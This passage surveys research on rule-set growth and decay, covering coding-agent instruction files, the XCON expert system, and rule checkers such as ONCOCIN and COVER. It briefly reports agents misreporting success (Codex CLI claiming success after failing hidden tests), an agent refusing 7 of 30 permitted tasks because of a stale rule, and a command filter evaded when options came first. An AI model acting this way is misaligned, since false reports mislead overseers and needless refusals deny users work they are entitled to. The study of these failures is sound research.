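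The Microsoft file covers only four weeks. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 public software projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life, with a net gain of 4.7 per commit (a saved change), excluding wholesale rewrites. Maintainers rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in commits that removed at least three-quarters of the file. After those commits, the file grew again, faster than before.

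If instructions mostly became outdated with age, older ones should be more likely to be removed. Chakrabarti found the opposite. The explanation offered is that maintainers forget why an instruction exists and then don't dare to delete it. In the model, the chance that someone still knows the reason after *a* commits is *e*⁻ᵇᵃ, which shrinks quickly. The chances of deletion then add up to a finite total, however long the file exists, so a fixed share *S* of instructions is never deleted individually. If developers add *A* instructions per commit, the expected length after *t* commits is roughly

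*A × S × t*

The file therefore grows linearly even if the work never changes. Chakrabarti fitted the model to the data and estimated that knowledge of an instruction's purpose had a half-life of 3.1 commits and that *S* was about 75%. The data are observational, so other causes may contribute, but developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which supports the explanation.

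Chakrabarti also tested the idea in an experiment where one language model maintained a set of instructions for another and saw only reports of failures. After 51 rounds, the set was 211% larger than a reference set. When the first model could attach a note to each instruction, recording the failure behind it and what had happened since, the set was only 1.4% larger than the reference, and the instructions worked equally well. This is good evidence that such notes help to limit bloat. In the public projects, only 0.9% of instructions included a reason.

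Deleting instructions without this information can make an agent perform worse. In a small test on 11 real files, the maintainers' own rewrites had cut the average from 111 instructions to 27, and the share of requirements that an agent met fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. When a model pruned the original files using reconstructed reasons for the instructions, it removed far fewer of them, and the agent met 44.2% of the requirements.

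Chakrabarti nevertheless advises against automatically deleting safety-relevant instructions and wants a person to approve other deletions. This caution makes sense because a rule against a rare disaster will look useless in almost any short test.

Limiting the size of one instruction file may only move the growth to other files. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) covers six weeks of a personal system that required a logged fix for every repeatable failure. The main instruction file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks, and a new automatic limit then brought it down to 1,435 by the end. Over the six weeks, the full rule set tripled from 4,921 to 15,122 words because the rules moved into other files. A manual clean-up cut the total by a third, but the total began growing again immediately.

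### Whether length does harm

Growth matters less if agents cope well with long files. So far, controlled studies have found little effect of length itself.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents real programming tasks with and without instruction files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could be chance (*p* = 0.21). Files written by a language model lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20% or more. The agents followed the instructions. For example, they used the tool *uv* 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The extra cost came from the additional testing and searching that the files prompted. A file's length had no significant effect, but the developers' files averaged 641 words, far fewer than the Microsoft team's instructions.

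*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable change in success across 288 runs with two agents. The study had only 17 tasks and would have missed even a 30-point effect nearly half the time. When the agents narrowly failed a task, the cause was usually poor implementation, not a missing fact that a file could have supplied.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested configuration files of 25 to 500 lines over 1,650 sessions. The agent had to begin each function it wrote with a fixed comment. Neither the length of the file nor a contradictory instruction in a second file had a detectable effect on compliance. Within a session, however, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function. The finding on length is evidence against the common belief that agents ignore long files, but it covers one trivial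 rule that applied to every function. A guard model with a long list of rules must also decide which ones apply to each case, which is harder.

A short rule file can harm legitimate work more than a long one if its rules conflict, even when each rule is sensible on its own. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word file on four agents. One rule told them to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another told them to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't ask for the keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests barely changed. OpenAI's Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported success although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict and ran each combination only once, so the size of the effect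 is uncertain.

### Instructions that have gone out of date

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier survey by Treude and Baltes found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects.

Coding agents tend to follow their instruction files even when they can see that the code contradicts them. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and the code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

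Xu and Wu then added one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagrees with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all tests passed. The same instruction would be risky for safety rules. If a rule forbids storing passwords in plain text but the existing code stores them that way, an agent that defers to the code will repeat the fault. Xu and Wu distinguish descriptions of the code, which an agent can check, from rules, which it should follow.

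A stale instruction can also do harm that doesn't show in the final result. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated instructions from real projects and had agents fix bugs with each instruction left alone, corrected or deleted. One was a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, but one of the two models took about two more steps than with the corrected command, an increase of a third. In 19 of that model's 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests, yet the software reported the command as successful. A safety rule that relied on such a check could give false assurance for a long time.

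No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the same problem would recur in every later session. Correcting the outdated line stopped agents from using old locations. Deleting the line was less reliable, because in one project agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs.

Rules can also become obsolete because the model has improved. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures on a newer model, with and without the fixes made after them. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of these the failure didn't recur even without its fix. The evidence is limited, since each condition had three runs and only one case really tested removing a written rule. Still, it shows why the Microsoft study's lack of a control group matters, since some mistakes may stop without the rules. The 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a team could afford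 to repeat such a test after every change of model.

One rule also decayed by accident during the replays. It required the agent to question non-essential work when a deadline was near. The replayed files contained old deadlines, but the computer's clock showed a later date, so the deadlines looked imminent. The agent declined 7 of the 30 tasks, although nobody had edited the rule.

### Moving rules out of the file

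*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a product of about a million lines of code, all written by the company's Codex agent. The team first used a single large AGENTS.md file, which crowded out the task and became "a graveyard of stale rules", in which agents couldn't tell what was still true. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. Automated checks test whether those documents are current and properly linked, and an agent regularly looks for outdated passages and proposes corrections. When a written rule doesn't work well enough, the team enforces it with code.

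Lopopolo gives no measurements of the old and new arrangements, so the account shows what one team found workable but not how much it gained. The controlled studies support the complaint about stale rules but give little support to the one about length, although they tested much smaller files.

Rules in code have their own faults. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's system used text patterns to block dangerous commands. It blocked a harmless edit because the edit quoted a forbidden command, and the same false positive recurred weeks later. It also missed another forbidden command when extra options came before the part the pattern matched. Automatic checks reliably stopped outdated counts in the documentation, but each check covered only a narrow kind of error, and a different kind appeared within one to nine days.

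## XCON: a commercial rule set in which half the rules changed each year

XCON was an expert system that the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation depended on. Its rules concerned hardware such as cables and cabinets, not safety. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

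### How XCON's rules fired

Digital let customers combine parts freely, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check each order for missing parts and decide where every component would go. Digital had failed several times to write a conventional program for this. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started work on a rule-based program, first called R1 and later XCON. It added whatever an order lacked and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Technicians then built the machine from the diagrams.

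McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes how the program worked. It kept a working memory, which held facts about the order and the partly finished configuration, and repeated three steps:

1. Find every rule whose conditions match facts in the working memory.
2. Choose one of these rules.
3. Carry out its actions, which add, change or delete facts.

The program stopped when no rule matched any more. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

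Several rules usually matched at once, and often it made no difference which one fired first. When it did matter, XCON relied heavily on a "special case" strategy. If one rule used all the facts that another used and at least one more, XCON chose the rule with more facts. For example, a general rule might put any circuit board in the next free slot, while a second rule covers boards that also need space on a cabinet's panel and checks for that space first. The second rule would fire before the first because it uses more facts, although neither rule refers to the other.

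### From 250 rules to thousands

*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) gives rule counts for the first two years. The counts for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which retells a retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. The last count comes from *Configuring the Computer System*, a University of Auckland course text.

| Date | Rules | Source |
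|---|---|---|
| April 1979, first demonstration | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

Other counts differ. *R1 And Beyond* (1984), by Polit, who worked at Digital, gives 2,500 rules, fewer than the figure for November 1983. The article began as a talk at a 1983 conference, so its count may be older. It also says XCON had 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980, which fits the version before the rewrite. The jump from 6,200 to 10,129 is harder to explain, and the two counts may not cover the same programs.

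The turnover figure also comes in two versions. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues cite Bachant's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's "product knowledge" changed each year. This knowledge could include component descriptions, which XCON stored separately from its rules.

Half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year, which is 3,100 rules, or about 60 a week. Between late 1983 and 1987 the set grew by a net 800 or so rules a year, only about a quarter of the 3,100, so most of the work was probably on existing rules.

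It isn't clear how evenly the changes were spread across the rules. If they fell at random, only one rule in eight would be untouched after three years. If maintainers kept returning to the same rules, half the set could stay as it was. A test of the whole set would go out of date much faster if the changes were random.

### Easy to add, hard to change

McDermott was optimistic about upkeep in his early papers. The 1980 report describes refining and extending the program as "quite easy", and the 1981 article reports that XCON had gained two unplanned capabilities with virtually no change to its existing rules. This is consistent with what Soloway and colleagues found six years later. People could add a rule without reading the rest because each rule stated the situation it applied to, but changing a rule was riskier because its effect could depend on rules it didn't mention.

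The order in which rules fired was one such dependence. About 100 rules in the first version tested whether a subtask was finished. They fired last because each was a more general case of the other rules for its subtask, and none contained an explicit instruction to fire last. If a maintainer had added a condition to one of them, it might no longer have counted as the general case and could have fired too early. McDermott eventually found that XCON didn't need these rules, since a subtask was finished once no rule for it matched.

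The rules also mixed facts about computers with instructions about what to do next. The Auckland text reproduces a rule from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) that puts one type of disk drive in a cabinet. The rule has 14 conditions, and about six of them mainly control the order of work. One requires XCON to have placed all the disks on a different connection first, and another requires it to have filled every disk space in another type of cabinet. Someone who wanted to know which disks fit in which cabinets would have to separate those facts from the scheduling.

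The same rule also does several jobs. It places the disk, marks the space as used, connects the disk to its controller and writes labels for two diagrams. Changing the diagrams could therefore mean editing a rule about disks, which might break the placement. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) identifies this as a major difficulty with large expert systems in general. The function of each rule is usually not well specified, so maintainers struggle to understand and modify it.

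New products could make a correct rule wrong. The disk rule applies to every computer except five models that it lists by name. If Digital released a sixth model with the same restriction, the rule would wrongly apply to it until someone added it to the list. The maintainers would also have to find any other rules with such lists, and no information about the new model would identify them.

### Changes from outside and changes from earlier edits

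XCON's maintainers had to make some changes because Digital's products or needs had changed, and others because of how people had written the earlier rules. The yearly figure of 50% includes both kinds of change, but McDermott's account of 1980 makes it possible to separate them roughly for that year.

The rewrite in the first half of 1980 gives an idea of the internal problem. McDermott and three colleagues spent about four months of combined work on it and cut the set from 750 rules to 500:

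| Change in the 1980 rewrite | Rules |
|---|---|
| Removed tests for finished subtasks | −100 |
| Removed rules that looked up component data, which a new version of the rule language made unnecessary | −50 |
| Removed by cutting redundancy, generalising and simplifying | −150 |
| Added for new capabilities | +25 |
| Added to replace ordinary program code | +25 |

The 150 rules are the best measure of bloat from accumulation. They made up a fifth of the set after less than a year of adding rules whenever an expert found a mistake. In some cases, many rules did what one general rule could do. McDermott was surprised by how much smaller the new version was, and expected XCON to need at least one more rewrite.

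XCON gained about 350 rules between June and December 1980, about 250 of them to meet new demands. Some 100 handled special requests from customers, and another 100 planned where the cabinets would stand in a room. About 50 dealt with incomplete orders, which made up a fifth of all orders. XCON had always added the missing parts to such orders, as McDermott intended, but the factory wanted to build what it could while it asked the customer about the rest. The old rules were not wrong, but people now wanted to use the program differently. The remaining 100 or so rules added knowledge that error reports had shown was missing.

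Evidence from AT&T also suggests that much of the turnover was unavoidable. Wright and colleagues built a similar system there for telephone equipment, using a language that kept product knowledge separate from the rest of the program and checked it for contradictions. Some of AT&T's products still changed at nearly the rate reported for XCON, on a schedule the developers didn't control.

The number of rules that maintainers edit in a year is roughly

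*number of outside changes × rules edited per change*

plus any clean-up of the set itself. The company's products and customers determine the first factor, while the structure of the rule set affects the second. A new model that requires one edit in a well-organised set might require thirty in a set where many rules list models by name. A better rule language can reduce only the second factor and the clean-up.

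### RIME: giving each rule one job

Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and started to write XCON's successor in it. RIME makes the steps of problem solving explicit and gives each rule a type according to the step it serves. A rule then doesn't need extra conditions to make it fire at the right moment. Divided in this spirit, the disk rule might become four:

- a rule that proposes the disk cabinet as a place for the disk;
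- a rule that rejects the proposal while another suitable cabinet has free space;
- a rule that prefers the disk whose controller is closest to the processor;
- a rule that carries out the placement and records the connection.

To change the order in which XCON fills the cabinets, a maintainer would edit only the second rule. The split also turns one rule into four, so a rule set can become easier to maintain while its rule count rises. The number of rules alone is therefore a poor measure of bloat.

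According to Wright and colleagues, Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person, so the company also divided the rules into modules to let each maintainer specialise. Yen and colleagues took explicit control further in their own rule system, CLASP, where each operation declares how the program should choose when several methods apply. An operation that displays a car's status can use every method that applies, so that the driver sees all the warnings, while another operation can use only the most specific one.

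Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier XCON would be to maintain in RIME while Digital was still writing the new version. Although they could judge at that stage whether the rules were easier to understand and whether a typical change affected fewer of them, they could not observe how easy the new version would be to maintain after half its rules had changed every year for several years, which was the problem RIME had to solve.

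The effect of the new language is also hard to separate from the effect of starting again. The 1980 rewrite had already made XCON smaller and clearer, and only 50 of the rules it removed had become unnecessary because of the new language version. Any careful rewrite in 1987 would probably have helped too. A fair test would have compared the RIME version with a fresh version in the old language as both went through the same product changes.

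### What the upkeep cost and what it bought

Digital planned a group of 12 people to run XCON in its first year: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain the rules and three to fit XCON into the company's procedures. Five maintainers meant one for every 170 rules at the end of 1980. Each of them needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit reports that Digital later set up a formal training programme of a 14-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship. When the company adopted a second expert system, XCON's maintainers had no time to look after the new one. Polit considers maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system.

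Testing also took a lot of expert time. Before Digital put XCON into regular use, six experts spent about 58 hours checking its output for 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and the company expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long. But the test had made the rules look more complete than they were. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, which McDermott attributes to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

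Problem reports about XCON fell about evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component data, errors in the order as entered, and cases where XCON was right and the person reporting the problem was confused. Only about two in five called for a change to the rules. At Digital, an engineer diagnosed each report before anyone edited anything. A system that wrote a new rule after every report would have written about three in five of them needlessly, and some of those rules would have broken correct configurations. Guardrails that learn from complaints or from a model's judgement of harm face the same serious risk.

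Despite these costs, Digital kept XCON in use because it saved money. According to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy and savings of $25 million a year. The Auckland text reports that Digital claimed savings of about $40 million a year. The two savings figures may refer to different years, and it is unclear how Digital calculated them or whether it deducted maintenance costs. Even $25 million a year would have paid for a large maintenance group.

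Digital's products would have kept changing without XCON, and the people who configured orders by hand would have had to learn every change too, so high turnover is not by itself a sign of failure. XCON's mistakes were also easier to notice than those of many guardrails, because a wrong configuration usually became apparent when someone tried to build the machine. A user who receives a needless refusal may give up without telling the maintainers.

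### What carries over to plain-language safety rules

Plain-language rules can also go out of date when the things they name change. A safety rule that names a tool or a folder, like rules 2 and 5 of the file agent, has the same weakness as XCON's list of five computers. Describing the relevant property instead, such as "any tool that deletes files permanently", avoids some edits, but the model must then decide which tools have that property and may get it wrong.

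Plain language also makes it easy to combine several functions in one rule. A single sentence might describe an attack, require a refusal and prescribe its wording. If the developers later want politer refusals, they must edit a rule that also determines what the guardrail blocks. It would help to follow RIME's division of labour and store conditions, verdicts and responses separately. AgentGuard's five fields partly separate them.

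Firing order matters less for guardrails than it did for XCON, where one rule's actions changed the facts that the next rule applied to. If a guardrail checks its rules one by one and those rules can only refuse, their order can't affect the verdict. Order matters again when a guardrail also takes actions. For example, AIR can delete an exposed file after an incident, so any rule it checks afterwards applies to a different set of files.

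XCON's size was less of a burden at run time than it would be for a guard model that reads its whole rule set, which has to process more text with each added rule. McDermott reports that the time for each step was essentially independent of the number of rules, because of how the rule language matched them to the facts. The average time per order doubled during 1980, from 2.5 to 5 minutes on the same computer, but mainly because orders became more complex and incomplete ones needed a second run.

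## ONCOCIN's rule checker and the programs that followed it

In 1980, McDermott's team rewrote XCON by hand and removed about 150 unneeded rules. Soon afterwards, researchers at Stanford University wrote a program that automatically checked the rules of another system, ONCOCIN, for faults. ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. Each treatment had a protocol that specified the drugs, the tests and the reasons for changing a dose.

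Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1982) that the checker compared the rules with each other instead of running test cases. So they could use it while still writing ONCOCIN, before the program could advise on any patient. Preece says in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that most researchers consider it the first tool of its kind.

### How the checker worked

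An ONCOCIN rule sets one value, such as the dose of a drug, when its conditions hold. It also has a context, which names the drugs or treatments the rule covers. Rule 75, for example, covers the drugs in two combinations. It sets the dose at 75% of the previous one if the patient is starting again after an aborted treatment cycle and the blood counts don't require a reduction.

The checker worked in five steps:

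1. It grouped the rules that set the same value in the same context.
2. It listed every condition that any rule in the group used.
3. It made a table with one row for each possible combination of answers to those conditions.
4. It entered the rules that applied in each row and the value each one gave.
5. It reported the rows with a possible fault.

If two rules applied in the same row, the checker reported a conflict when they gave different values and redundancy when they gave the same value. It reported subsumption when two rules gave the same value but one had extra conditions. If no rule applied in a row, a rule might be missing.

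Suwa and colleagues show the checker at work after someone had added one rule and deleted another. The group set the dose of the drug Cytoxan in one combination of drugs. It used three conditions with two relevant answers each, so the table had eight rows. In these four, the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose:

| Treatment cycle | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that apply | Report |
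|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 67 and 667, same dose | Redundancy |
| First | No | None | Missing rule |
| Later | Yes | 69 and 600, different doses | Conflict |
| Later | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 covered the other four rows. In one of them, rule 80 also applied and gave a different dose. The checker didn't report a conflict because rule 76 was a default that ONCOCIN tried only if the ordinary rules failed. The checker therefore had to account for the order in which ONCOCIN tried its rules.

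The method is easy to apply by hand to the file agent's first three rules. Rule 1 forbids all deletions, rule 2 forbids deletions in the home folder, and rule 3 allows the deletion of temporary files.

| Temporary file? | In the home folder? | Rules that apply | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1, 2 and 3 | Conflict |
| Yes | No | 1 and 3 | Conflict |
| No | Yes | 1 and 2 | Redundancy |
| No | No | 1 | None |

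If a maintainer deleted rule 1, the last row would be empty and the checker would report a missing rule. That made sense for ONCOCIN, since every patient needs a dose. But if a guardrail's rules can only refuse, and it allows whatever they don't block, an empty row may be intentional. The checker would still report every permitted combination as a missing rule, so checking for gaps is of little use there unless somebody also writes down what the guardrail should allow.

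### What it found in ONCOCIN

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically as they built the rule set. It found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundant rules, usually because a rule had the wrong context and so ended up in the wrong table. Suwa and colleagues don't report how many faults the checker found or how many of its reports were false alarms.

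In one false alarm, the checker proposed a rule for a combination of answers that made no medical sense. When the team discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no conditions were different values of a single condition, and that ONCOCIN should store them that way. The specialists and programmers also found the tables much easier to understand than a list of rules, which made the rules easier to change.

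The program could check only the rules that a recent edit affected. A guardrail that writes its own rules could use this mode to test each new rule before storing it.

### From one table to four kinds of anomaly

ONCOCIN's checker looked only at rules within one table. Its successors looked further, and Preece and colleagues compare five of the programs using four kinds of anomaly, meaning a pattern that suggests an error:

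- *Redundancy:* a rule adds nothing to the final conclusions.
- *Ambivalence:* a possible input leads to conclusions that can't all be true. Conflict between two rules is the simplest form.
- *Circularity:* a chain of rules leads back to its own starting point, as when one rule infers B from A and another infers A from B.
- *Deficiency:* a possible input leads to no final conclusion.

CHECK, which Nguyen and colleagues wrote at the Lockheed Corporation in 1985, compared every pair of rules in the whole set. It recorded in one table whether the two rules' conditions were the same, different or contradictory, or whether one list of conditions contained the other, and in a second table it recorded the same for their conclusions. In a third table it recorded which conclusions served as conditions of other rules, and it searched this table for loops.

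CHECK reported a conflict only if two rules had identical conditions. It would have missed the conflict between rules 1 and 3 of the file agent, because rule 3 has an extra condition. Preece and colleagues also note that CHECK's developers published no results from real rule sets.

Later tools followed whole chains of rules. Suppose one rule infers B from A, a second infers C from B and a third infers C from A. The third rule is redundant, but comparing the rules in pairs would not reveal this. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, computed which combinations of inputs led to each conclusion, then compared them. COVER, which Preece's group developed in Montreal with funding from Bell Canada, used a similar method and added a practical way to look for missing rules.

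Searching for chains matters less for most guardrails, because their rules usually map a request directly to a verdict. It would matter if one rule labelled a request "suspicious" and other rules used that label as a condition.

### Errors in finished rule sets

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran COVER on five rule sets whose developers had finished testing and delivered them. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, gives the counts for four of these:

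| Rule set | Size (rules and similar items) | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency | Total per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, fault diagnosis | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 3M, product advice (TAPES) | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 10.9 |
| UK health service, care planning (DISPLAN) | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 | 16.3 |
| Bell Canada, fault diagnosis (DMS1) | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

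Preece calls these anomalies, but the table seems to count only those that were true errors. For instance, it lists no deficiency for DMS1, although Preece and Shinghal describe a harmless one there. DISPLAN's figures for redundancy and conflict also appear to be swapped, because the earlier paper lists more redundancies than conflicts. Neither problem changes the main result that ordinary testing had left dozens of errors in these rule sets.

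The largest set had the fewest errors for its size, so these four cases don't suggest that the error rate rises as a set grows, though four sets from different organisations are a weak test of that. How developers wrote the rules may matter more than the size of the set. DISPLAN was the only one of the five that made much use of variables, which let one rule apply to many things. Preece and Shinghal think such rules give designers more chances to make mistakes.

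Some of the errors show what can go wrong as a rule set grows. DISPLAN's developers had introduced the idea that some assessments of a patient were irrelevant, along with a general rule that an irrelevant assessment means no problem. They left in place an older rule that reached the same conclusion for lucid patients, which still worked but was now redundant.

A conflict in DISPLAN was harder to see. Under one rule, a homeless patient would not be going home. Another rule marked every category of home assessment as irrelevant for homeless patients. "Going home" was one of those categories, so the system reached two values for it. As with the *HttpClient* rules in the Microsoft file, neither rule included the fact that made them conflict. COVER could find the conflict because DISPLAN's rule set listed the categories.

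NASA's rule set was a prototype for diagnosing faults in a jet-powered backpack for astronauts. One rule should have reported a component failure, but somebody had written "off" instead of "on", so the rule required a combination of settings that could never occur. A person reading the list would probably have assumed the rule covered this failure. Rushby and Crow (1990) also found errors in this system in a separate analysis, *Detection, Isolation, and Recovery in the Manned Maneuvering Unit*.

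### Harmless anomalies

ONCOCIN's checker looked for several kinds of fault, but Suwa and colleagues regarded only conflict as certain to be an error. Redundant rules did no immediate harm in ONCOCIN because it stopped looking for a value once a rule had supplied it. But in a system that adds up evidence, two copies of a rule count the same evidence twice. An expert may even do this deliberately, writing a narrow rule to add a little weight to a broader one. The same would apply to a guardrail that adds up risk scores.

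Preece and Shinghal found three kinds of anomaly that were often intentional. Some designers used loops, and others left out cases where the system should do nothing. COVER's output also included a proposed rule for a case that would never happen in practice, in which a technician finds that a fuse has not blown and then replaces it.

The third kind was a narrow rule followed by a broader default. In DMS1, one rule covered a fault that lit four warning lamps. The next rule covered three of the same lamps and told the technician to replace fewer circuit cards. The software tried the rules in order, so it reached the second rule only if the fourth lamp was off. Nothing in the rule set stated this condition. The developers could have added "and the fourth lamp is off" to the second rule, but decided against it because it would have made the rules more complex.

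Applying only the first rule that matches is risky when a program adds the rules. If the program puts each new rule at the end of the list, a narrow rule added after a broad one that covers the same cases will never take effect. A checker that accounts for order could report this, but one that ignores order would report the same subsumption whether the narrow rule came first or last.

People therefore have to review the reports, and Suwa and colleagues wanted the checker to record their explanations so that it wouldn't raise the same false alarm again. Preece and Shinghal found that the simplest checks were the most worthwhile, because they take little effort and what they find is very likely to be an error. These checks look for conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses, and inputs that no rule mentions. In a guardrail, such a check would catch rule 5 of the file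 agent, which names a tool that no longer exists, if the checker had a current list of tools.

### What the checks cost

The simplest checks go through the rules once, so their cost grows in proportion to the number of rules. Comparing every pair of *n* rules takes

*n(n − 1) / 2*

comparisons. For a set of XCON's size in 1987, with 6,200 rules, that is about 19.2 million. A current computer can make that many simple comparisons in seconds. Checking one new rule against the rest takes only 6,200.

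But comparing rules in pairs misses some redundancies, even when the rules don't form chains. Suppose one rule forbids deletions in the home folder, a second forbids deletions outside it, and a third forbids deletions of large files. The third is redundant because the first two together cover every file, though neither alone covers every large file.

A search for missing rules can take far more computation, because each extra condition multiplies the number of combinations. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give about a million rows, and forty give about a trillion. ONCOCIN's checker avoided this because its tables were small. Preece's group had two rule sets, of about 150 and 500 rules. In each, over 90% of the rules set the same value, so they would have shared one table. Guardrails are likely to have this problem too, since all their rules decide the same thing, whether to allow or refuse.

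To reduce the search, COVER tested only combinations of conditions that the existing rules linked. It started with the smallest combinations, and if it found a gap, it didn't list the larger ones that contained it. For a set of 162 rules with 16 inputs, each with six possible values, a full table would have needed 6¹⁶ rows, or about 2.8 trillion. COVER generated 168,000 combinations.

The first shortcut is a weakness when checking safety rules. If one rule covers reading private files and another covers sending email, but no rule mentions both, COVER would never test the combination. Yet an agent emailing a private file may be the most serious case the rules fail to cover.

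The number of chains can also grow exponentially as rules are added. Preece reports a study of parts of ONCOCIN's rule set in which the number of possible paths rose from at least 30 with 4 rules to at least 8,163 with 29, doubling on average with about every three added rules. In the late 1980s, KB-Reducer needed 10 hours of processor time to check 570 rules completely.

Real rule sets were usually easier to check than the worst case, mainly because their inference chains were short. Engineers at Boeing used a later version of KB-Reducer on seven of the company's systems and found a variety of faults. None of the systems reached the worst case, but the tool still took so much computation that its developers recommended checking only what had changed.

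XCON would have been a poor candidate for these tools regardless of cost. Preece explains that the tools treat rules as statements that always hold, and work less well when rules are steps in a procedure. XCON's rules were such steps, so two that looked contradictory might never have applied at the same time.

### Passing every check and still being wrong

The checkers compare rules only with each other or with facts that someone has declared. They have no other information about what the rules should do, so they would find nothing wrong with a rule set that contains only "allow every deletion", which has no conflict, redundancy, circularity or gap.

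Researchers have measured this limit by planting faults in rule sets. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reviews several such experiments. In one, at the University of Minnesota, a simple checker found 19% to 38% of the planted faults, depending on the stage of development at which the faults entered. Tests based on the system's intended behaviour found 62% to 92%. The comparison favoured testing because the system had only 41 rules, so the researchers could test it exhaustively.

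In an experiment on two systems for nuclear power, people who used an extended version of COVER found 59% of the planted faults. Groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. At the University of Savoie, two checkers and a program that generated test cases together found at least 61% of the faults in each of three altered versions of a 207-rule system. More than 70% of the detected faults were each found by only one of the three tools, which is a good reason to combine checking with testing. These percentages depend on which faults the researchers chose to plant, so they don't predict how many errors a checker would miss elsewhere.

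A rule set that passes a check can also develop a conflict later without any edit to its rules. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, show how rules can appear consistent until a new fact makes two of them apply together. Suppose a guardrail allows deletions in scratch folders and blocks them in project folders. The rules don't conflict until a developer creates a scratch folder inside a project folder. Zhang and Luqi conclude that a checker should consider every fact that could legitimately arise, as well as those true now. That is difficult to do for an agent whose files and tools keep changing.

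### Formal checks on current policies

Some current systems write their rules in a form that can be checked this way. Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. Amazon's analysis tools for Cedar translate the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for a case satisfying a formula, can then compare two versions of a policy across all possible requests. It can also find a permission that never takes effect because a prohibition always overrides it. Rule 3 of the file agent would be such a permission under Cedar's priority order.

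Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon made generally available in 2025, use formal logic to check the answers of language models. A language model translates a company's written policy into logical rules, which a person can inspect and correct. When a chatbot gives an answer, a model translates that too, and a solver tests whether it is consistent with the rules. The service also looks for faults in the rules themselves, including contradictions and variables that no rule uses. The search for unused variables resembles the checks that Preece and Shinghal found most useful, which take little computation.

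The solver's result is certain only for the translated rules. If the model leaves out an exception when it translates the policy, the solver will enforce the rule without that exception. Translation can still help, because the policy is translated only once, a person can review the translation, and every later comparison of the rules is exact. But the model still has to translate each new answer, so some uncertainty remains at run time.

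### When the rules are plain language

Most guardrails that generate their own rules store them as sentences. Because rules 1 and 4 of the file agent are worded differently, ONCOCIN's checker would have put them in separate tables and reported no problem.

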